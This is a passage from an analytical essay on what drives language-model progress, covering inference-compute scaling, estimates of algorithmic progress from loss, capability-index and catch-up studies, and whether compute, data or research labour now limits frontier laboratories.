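The six additional correct answers from Flash cost $1.25 each. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is about half as high, Flash with a judge would cost slightly less per problem than Opus but would still be less accurate.

Some tasks gain nothing from these methods. Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks in simulated apps, but only 55 when it reviewed its own progress every two steps. An early mistake in these apps can change the environment, so the program can't just discard a bad attempt. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra changed the score by less than a point. Choosing the best run with the answer key added only 4.5 points, so even a perfect selector would have helped little. Higher reasoning effort didn't help either,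 but this was a weak test of longer reasoning because it used only 12 per cent more tokens.

### Accuracy against inference compute

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores rise with the number of tokens a model may use. The team, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual. The last column converts each average gain to a tenfold increase in tokens:

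| Benchmark | Token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

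The gain on TerminalBench was small because the budget increased only slightly, and scores were still rising at the limit. HealthBench scores had levelled off early.

The study plots these curves on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the number of tokens by ten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that this makes progress look steady even when the compute it requires is rising exponentially. If the FrontierMath curve continued in a straight line, the next 11.7 points would take 90 million more tokens, and the 11.7 after that would take 900 million. Repeating attempts until one succeeds also produces a nearly straight line over much of its range. A new model that shifts the curve to the left only reduces the tokens needed by a constant factor, so a steeper curve or a higher ceiling is better evidence of progress.

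The same pattern appears in cybersecurity, where AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI also found that about 8 per cent of its narrower tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million.

These curves overstate what most users would get. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers and counted a task as solved if any was right. In half the runs, the program told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems.

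A rising curve can also have two causes. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from doing a longer task, which needs more tokens just as a person needs about twice as long to do twice as much work. Part of the gain from larger budgets may therefore come from letting models finish long tasks that a smaller budget would have cut short.

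### How training and inference affect each other

Training determines how often a single attempt succeeds, which strongly affects the value of repeated sampling. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one correct answer, a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time needs about 230 attempts, one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time needs 22, and one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time needs four.

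Ruiloba Portilla compared the best models at different levels of training compute. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,000 inference tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million, 14 times as many. The models also differ in age and post-training, so training compute may not explain the whole gap.

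Two open models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a closer comparison. The larger one was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher at every token budget. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more per token, perhaps because the larger one had less room to improve.

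Post-training with reinforcement learning lengthens a model's reasoning but can make repeated sampling less useful. Architecture determines how much memory each reasoning token takes. According to McFadyen and colleagues, newer models improve mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, while their savings in tokens are less consistent.

Reinforcement learning also requires inference, because the policy has to write every answer it learns from. Suppose the example model writes eight answers of 8,000 tokens to one problem. Writing takes 2N operations per token and the update takes 6N, so writing is a quarter of the arithmetic. But if one H100 writes 32 answers at a time, these eight account for about 20 seconds of its time, while the update takes about 3 seconds at full speed.

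Cheaper inference lets a developer train on more attempts for the same money and generate worked solutions for later models at lower cost. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging give factors from 27 to 32,000. Larger models tend to learn more from the same reinforcement learning compute, but they generate each attempt more slowly, so the best model size for reinforcement learning depends partly on how fast the developer can sample.

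## Which inputs produced the gains so far

Language models have improved because developers put more compute into training them and because each operation now achieves more. Researchers compare the two by calculating effective compute, the amount of compute that an old method would need to match a new model:

effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain

If a developer trains with four times as much compute as a year ago, and its methods now need a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown 12-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated with logarithms. Compute contributed ln 4/ln 12, or 56 per cent, and better methods contributed the other 44 per cent.

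Researchers usually call the second factor algorithmic progress, but it covers much more than algorithms. They estimate how much compute a model used and credit algorithms with any improvement that compute doesn't explain. This remainder includes better optimisers and network designs, but also cleaner training text and, if the comparison uses finished assistants, better post-training.

The growth of compute is better known than the savings from better methods. According to Our World in Data, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Better methods therefore contribute more than compute only if they reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of more than 4.3 a year. Published estimates of that factor range from 1.6 to 60.

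### Threefold a year in pretraining loss

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses published results from 2012 to 2023 for 231 models, selected from over 400 because their results were reported in enough detail. The models were tested on Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank, a long-established collection of texts.

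The team added the year of publication, Y, to the Chinchilla formula and dropped the floor term E, which their data couldn't determine well:

L = A/N_eff^a + B/D_eff^b

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and the fit determines the two growth rates, g_N and g_D. The formula treats a later model as if it had more parameters and more training text than it actually had. Because C = 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss falls at the sum of the two rates. If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the text needed halved every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

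The fitted formula implies that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar median halving time of 7.8 months.

Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times, while physical compute grew roughly a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 58 per cent of the two combined.

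Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the credit, averaging what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose more compute alone would lower the loss by 0.6, better methods alone by 0.3, and both together by 0.7. Compute adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.5 of the 0.7. By this measure, larger models and more text explained 59 per cent of the improvement from a recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, and 93 per cent of the improvement from an early transformer to GPT-3.

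The study can't separate better text from better use of the same text, since both reduce the number of tokens a model needs. Developers also introduced new methods while they were scaling up, so it's hard to tell from a statistical fit whether the methods or the scaling lowered the loss. No pair of models in the data directly shows a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000. The estimated gain from the transformer alone is 7.2 times, or nearly two years of progress, but the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

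### Sixfold a year on a capability index

Loss on Wikipedia articles doesn't capture what a model gains from post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress with benchmark scores instead. They gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score follows

score = σ(s × (c − d))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty. Models that took both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one link the two, which puts all the models on one scale. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

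The team then related capability to training compute:

c = k × ln C + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute raises capability by about 0.39. Among the highest-scoring models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

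The figure of six is very uncertain, mainly because of k:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

A low k means that compute helps little, so the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to better methods. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. All 12 models also come from one company, and other developers' models may respond differently to compute.

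The estimate rises to about nine times a year, with a range from 3 to 40, if it is based on the models with the highest b rather than those with the highest scores. Some top-scoring models reached their scores by using a lot of compute with ordinary methods, so they understate how good the best methods had become.

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year in total. Better methods therefore account for slightly more than half of the improvement in this study, compared with well under half in the study of pretraining loss.

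### Catching up with an earlier model

The highest rates describe how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. They come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of models from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, the author picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to their compute over time. These are some of the results:

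| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 times |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1 times |

The median over all levels is 16× a year. Averaging the logarithms of the rates with subjective weights gives 57×, which is rounded to "60×" in the title. That average depends heavily on the score of 45, which covers only seven months. Leaving it out would lower the average to 25×.

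A reader commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the results depended heavily on two inefficient reference models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute on both to make up for weaker methods. If so, later models could match them more easily, and using GPT, Claude or Gemini models as the reference would show slower progress. When the author repeated the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16× per year and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×.

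The reader accepted that this refuted the original claim but noted that Grok 3 alone had probably caused the whole drop. The data also leave out most closed models, because outsiders can't estimate their compute well. OpenAI's o1, for example, might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, including it would have made the fitted line less steep.

Other biases raise the estimate. Developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text over time. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length, which replaces some training compute with inference compute that the analysis doesn't count.

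These objections weaken the figure of 60 more than the figure of 16. MIRI gives its author's overall expectation for the following year as 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The critical reader's forecast for one score level implied a fall of about 13 times. Both thought threefold was too low for catching up.

### Better text compared with better recipes

None of these estimates shows how much of the gain came from data. Patel and Han tried to measure this in an experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public collection of training text, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and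 upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a much larger web crawl, and its makers used a classifier to select text that should improve a model's performance.

The team used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they varied the model's size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. They also tuned the peak learning rate of every recipe except OLMo-2, which came with recommended values for small models. All runs used the same tokenizer, batch size and 2,048-token context.

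Loss on any one of the collections would have favoured the models trained on it. Patel and Han therefore scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They calculated compute-equivalent gains from the smallest budget at which a newer combination matched an older one's score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the results were:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
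|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Newer text | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The total for both follows from the yearly rate, which has an error range of 1.49 to 1.65.

The team also trained all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the text explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Better text therefore helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. The other 12 per cent includes random noise, since each combination had only one run.

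But changing both the text and the recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 15, compared with 44 if the separate savings had multiplied (3.7 × 12.0). One possible reason is that a model trained on the newest text needs less than 10¹⁸ FLOP to match the 2019 score, and newer recipes may help less in runs that small. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the transformer.

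The results come from very small training runs. The largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, is about a hundred-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. At 20 tokens per parameter, it trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText had enough text without repeating any. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of newer collections' quality but almost none of the benefit of their size, which matters a great deal in a large run.

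In other ways the small scale may exaggerate the value of data. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, whereas a large one can absorb it and still learn from the good text. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Recipe changes that keep large runs stable or handle long texts show little of their benefit at small scale.

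The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the questions in OLMES resemble ordinary English web text. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of programming. The benchmarks may have favored UltraFineWeb, since its classifier selected text to raise benchmark scores.

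Finally, the team didn't test synthetic text, expert writing or other new sources. Most of the collections are different selections from Common Crawl, so the 12-fold gain comes mainly from choosing better pages. Developers can't repeat that indefinitely because the supply of pages is limited. The experiment is good evidence that better text was the larger part of "algorithmic progress" in small pretraining runs, but weak evidence about the largest models.

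### Compute, shared progress and company advantages

Methods can also differ between developers, because some improvements spread through published papers and open models while others stay inside one company. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson that tried to separate these two kinds of improvement, using training and benchmark data for 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025.

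The team fitted scaling laws in which a model's performance depends on its compute, developer and release date. If models from all developers get better over a year without using more compute, the improvement counts as shared algorithmic progress. If one developer's models consistently beat others from the same period that used the same compute, the difference counts as that developer's own advantage. The team then used Shapley values to divide the differences in performance among compute, shared progress and developer advantage.

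At the frontier, scale alone explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Further from the frontier, shared progress and companies' own techniques mattered much more. This makes sense because developers of smaller models compete by getting more out of a limited budget.

The result for the frontier may overstate the effect of scale. The formula gives each developer a constant advantage, so if a developer's private methods improve while it scales up, much of that improvement would show up as an effect of compute. The leading developers also publish the least about their compute, so the data are weakest for the models that matter most to this conclusion.

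### Anthropic's account of its own models

In December 2026 Anthropic reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its own models. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that many of them used far less, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports.

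These are still very large runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 900 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. But it is only about a ninth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, so it would be badly wrong to assume that all leading models use similar amounts.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training. This rules out low-compute pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" doesn't exclude the possibility that the largest Claude models used more. Nesov had earlier guessed that pretraining for the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks that several of them used less than 10²⁶.

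Kaplan's statement is valuable because he knows the real figures, but outsiders can't turn it into a yearly rate. They would need to know how much compute several generations of models used, and Anthropic has given only an upper limit for most of one year's models. As 自由時報 notes, the company also hasn't said which new algorithms each model used or how much each technique contributed.

The compute of one training run also doesn't include the many smaller runs in which developers tested the methods that made it efficient. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Nor does it include the compute used to train a larger model that the new one learned from. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5, a bigger Anthropic model. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from compute used in other runs.

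The accounts from MIT and Anthropic can both be right, because the share of gains that comes from better methods depends on how fast a developer increases its training compute. If methods improve sixfold a year and compute grows 4.3-fold, methods contribute 55 per cent of the growth in effective compute. If compute only doubles, methods contribute 72 per cent. A company that keeps its runs below 10²⁶ operations while its models improve will therefore see algorithms as the main cause. Scale will appear more important in a comparison of many developers whose compute differs enormously.

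### Why the estimates differ

The table shows how much of the growth in effective compute each rate would explain if training compute grew 4.3-fold a year:

| What researchers measured | Period | Gain per year | Share due to methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of small base models on easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 24% |
| Pretraining loss | 2012–2023 | 3 | 43% |
| Capability index, highest-scoring models | to 2025 | 6 | 55% |
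| Capability index, models with the best methods | to 2025 | 9 | 60% |

The catch-up rates of 16 to 60 don't belong in this calculation, because a cheaper version of last year's model doesn't advance the frontier.

The estimates differ partly because some measure loss and others measure benchmark performance. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimates that methods improved somewhat less than threefold a year when measured by loss, but about 4.5-fold on useful tasks such as autonomous software engineering. Developers had shifted their effort towards reinforcement learning and towards text that raises task performance more than it lowers loss. A rate measured up to 2023 also excludes the faster rise in Epoch AI's index since April 2024. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, which may have narrowed the gap between loss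 and benchmarks.

The frontier and the models catching up with it also improve for different reasons. The first model to reach a new level is often expensive. Later developers know the level can be reached, may have read how the leader did it, and can train on text generated by the leader's model. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP training a large model, then distils it into an equally capable small one using another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This appears in the catch-up rate as a 20-fold gain, even though nobody could have trained the small model that way without the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate for this reason, while MIRI's estimate includes them because distillation is part of catching up.

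Scale affects every estimate, because some inventions, like the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If compute grew 4.3-fold a year, it would take about eight years to go from the smaller scale to the larger. Over that period, mixture-of-experts would appear to raise efficiency by about 18 per cent a year, even though nobody had improved it.

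Comparing 2012 methods with 2023 methods at today's scale therefore counts some of the effect of added compute as algorithmic progress, while an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP misses most of the benefit of such inventions. Davidson thinks AI companies avoid most of this distortion by measuring their progress every few months, because scale changes little in that time.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the gain since 2018 came from new ideas in the training recipe. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the transformer, the main improvement was correcting the 2020 advice to build models that were too large for their training text. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* replies with results from three families of models, including Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT from 2023. It finds that compute efficiency on HellaSwag, a test of everyday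 common sense, rose at least tenfold without distillation or synthetic text.

That is strong evidence that efficiency improved, but less clear evidence about recipes, because the developers also changed their training text. The reply also credits the Muon optimiser with a roughly twofold gain, well above the gains in carefully controlled tests. A tenfold gain on one benchmark is easier to reconcile with Patel and Han's result that most of the improvement came from the text.

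Estimates for 2026 rely more on judgement than on measurement. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of all AI progress to algorithmic progress, and the rest to more training compute and more spending on data. If training compute still grows 4.3-fold a year, a 60 per cent share requires methods to improve about ninefold a year, which is within the range of the capability-index estimates. An 80 per cent share would require them to improve more than 300-fold a year, so it is plausible only if training compute is growing much more slowly than before. If compute doubled each year, for example, methods would have to improve about 16-fold.

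## Which input limits capability now

The inputs that drove past progress aren't necessarily the ones a developer should increase next. Even if compute produced most of the gains since 2019, a shortage of good training tasks could limit capability more than compute does in 2027.

### What counts as a limit

An input limits capability if raising it by some percentage, with the others fixed, would improve the model more than raising any other input by the same percentage. Llama 3 8B is limited by its size, since the refitted Chinchilla constants imply that doubling its parameters would lower the loss by 0.037, while doubling its training text would lower it by only 0.007.

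This definition ignores prices. A well-run laboratory moves money between inputs until an extra dollar spent on each adds about the same capability. If it could buy everything at steady prices, no input would limit it more per dollar than another. Real shortages occur when money can't quickly buy more of an input, because the chip factories are full, few experts can write the tasks, or nobody has had the idea.

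Much also depends on substitution, or how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If compute can replace data and researchers, only compute can be a lasting limit. If it can't, a laboratory could double its chips and gain very little.

### Universities, smaller companies and leading laboratories

Compute is clearly the limit for an academic group with eight H100 chips. Running them for a year at 40 per cent of full speed yields about 10²³ FLOP and costs roughly $140,000 if the group rents them for $2 an hour each. The best model for that budget would train on about 570 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the public Dolma 3 mix. Most of the methods the group needs are also public.

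A smaller company usually starts from an open model, so another developer has already paid for the pretraining. Fine-tuning that model into a tax law assistant, for example, takes little compute, and ten times more compute would add little without new cases to learn from. The number of tasks that tax lawyers have written and checked is more likely to limit the assistant's capability.

Leading laboratories have thousands of times more compute than the academic group and have already used much of the text that's easy to collect. They also can't copy a better model, because nobody has one. Researchers disagree most about which input limits these laboratories.

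### The case for compute

Spending on compute covers much more than final training runs. At 40 per cent of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would account for about a sixth of the total. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than this calculation assumes, but much of the remainder must have gone to experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and the models that staff use.

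In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing how it divides this compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. During one week in July, AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of its research and development compute and safety work used about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That week may not be typical, since the shares can change when a large training run starts or stops.

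OpenAI's spending seems to have followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the company had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. By its estimate, about $5 billion of this went to research and development, and only a minority of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company in 2027 would use 35 per cent of its compute for research experiments and 20 per cent for generating synthetic training data.

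The strongest reason to see compute as the limit is that a laboratory can turn it into other inputs by generating text, producing millions of attempts for reinforcement learning and running AI agents that do research. More compute also makes some ideas more useful, since designs such as the transformer save more compute in larger runs. Forethought compares two estimates of the compute that better pretraining methods saved between 2017 and 2025. The saving was about 21,400-fold at the growing scale developers used, but would have been about 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Both figures rest on the same long extrapolation from small models, so their ratio is rough.

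Shifting compute to reinforcement learning gave capability an unusual boost. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, estimates that this horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute spending. A laboratory that raises this share from 2 to 50 per cent multiplies its reinforcement learning compute by 25 without buying more chips, but it can do that only once. After that, its reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than its total compute.

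### Chips, power and money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

The leading laboratories have kept up this pace partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the operational supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent over the year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Taking every chip in the world would have increased their compute only 3.3- to 5-fold, which is about one more year of growth at Anthropic's rate. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of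 chips.

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to a November 2026 overview described in Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*. Epoch AI had already found in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. This affects research because chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time.

Power is harder to expand than a budget. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 20 million of them would need 28 gigawatts, about the output of 28 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so they would need less power for the same computation. Even so, the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and each new record requires all that power at one site.

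Money may run short later. Downing reports that Anthropic has signed contracts for about $800 billion of chips, 20 times its current annual spending on compute. It can pay for them only if its revenue or funding from investors keeps growing quickly.

### Chinese laboratories under chip controls

US export controls are close to an experiment on compute, because they restrict Chinese laboratories' access to it and largely leave the other inputs alone. These laboratories have strong researchers, read the same papers as American ones and can collect much of the same text. Their best open models trail the leading American models by only some months, though they should be far behind if capability depended on compute alone.

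This is weaker evidence for ideas over compute than it seems, because the controls never cut compute off completely. Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. They could also train on the answers of American models. Von Werra argues in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* that such training prevents any laboratory with a public interface from staying ahead for long. A follower can therefore stay close with little compute even if the leader's progress depends on having a lot.

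Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centres entirely.

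Such a delay would show that compute matters, but we can't tell how much without knowing what share of its compute Moonshot would lose. If progress is proportional to compute, Moonshot would have to lose half its compute to progress at half the pace. If progress grows only as compute to the power of 0.45, as in one model of AI research, it would have to lose nearly four fifths. The forecast is also weak evidence because it comes from anonymous sources and concerns release dates, not capability. A company may delay a release because it lacks the chips to serve customers.

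### The case for data

Von Werra argues that models are good at the tasks their data covers well and fragile elsewhere. Programming has the richest public record. GitHub holds 28 million public repositories, with the revisions and discussions that led to the finished code. Early models were poor at mathematics and improved once developers gathered more mathematical data, up to 1 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-Math, including synthetic text. Science is harder because papers leave out most of the failed experiments and discarded designs, and because checking a claim can require a physical laboratory.

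The pattern is real, but it could have other causes. Answers in programming and mathematics can also be checked automatically, and programming has many paying customers, so developers have put more compute and researchers into both. Capability would be uneven in the same way if it were limited by a shortage of reliable graders or by how much effort developers spent on each subject.

Von Werra also writes that superhuman data would already have produced superhuman models. OpenAI's recent models have produced mathematics that no human text contained. The useful training data for that work probably included solutions that models found themselves and that a program or another model approved. This favours a narrower version of the argument, in which tasks with reliable graders are the scarce input and compute is used to generate attempts at them.

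The three kinds of data differ in how easily compute can replace them:

- **High-quality text.** Developers may exhaust the public stock around 2028, but they can repeat or rephrase it up to a point. Forethought cites a study, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps small runs but that with enough compute it's best not to filter at all. If so, large runs need less carefully selected text than small ones.
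- **Expert feedback.** Better selection can reduce the number of labels tenfold in simulation, but compute can't supply a judgement that no available model can make.
- **Tasks with graders.** A model can write new programming problems and their tests. It can't easily write a reliable test of whether a business plan was good.

Spending on data is much less public than spending on compute, and the best available figures are from 2025. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of about 500,000 books. That is roughly $3,000 per book, but it was a settlement for past copying, not a market price for text. Reuters reported that Surge AI, which sells human feedback and other training data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2024. The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments for reinforcement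 learning.

These sums are large, but small compared with Anthropic's current compute spending of nearly $40 billion a year. A laboratory that could double its supply of useful tasks for another billion dollars would presumably do so. This suggests that either data matters less than compute and extra tasks would add little, or too few good tasks are for sale.

### The case for research ideas and labour

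A model limited by ideas would improve faster if more or better researchers worked on it, even with the same chips. This was hard to test until recently because laboratories hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. AI agents that do research have begun to make the test easier, since they can increase research labour much faster than a company can build data centres.

METR studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with about 15 staff interviews and access to internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that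 AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes.

The estimate is sensitive to choices in the analysis. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4, and other choices give between 1.1 and 2.9. It also covers well-specified tasks, on which models may improve faster than on the messier work that people do. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

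The cause of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before and plausibly due to AI rather than extra compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it may reach this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already reached it.

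### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that experiments limit research and labour doesn't. They use two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the training compute, and E is the compute spent on experiments. A is the compute-equivalent gain from better methods. The exponent λ measures how strongly research responds to experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

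Dividing the second equation by A shows that methods improve at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate falls when A^β grows faster than E^λ and rises when it grows more slowly, so A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E. If F is a power law and both kinds of compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

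For example, suppose compute grows 4.3-fold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to 2.1-fold a year, improvement in methods slows to 1.9-fold and effective compute grows only 3.9-fold.

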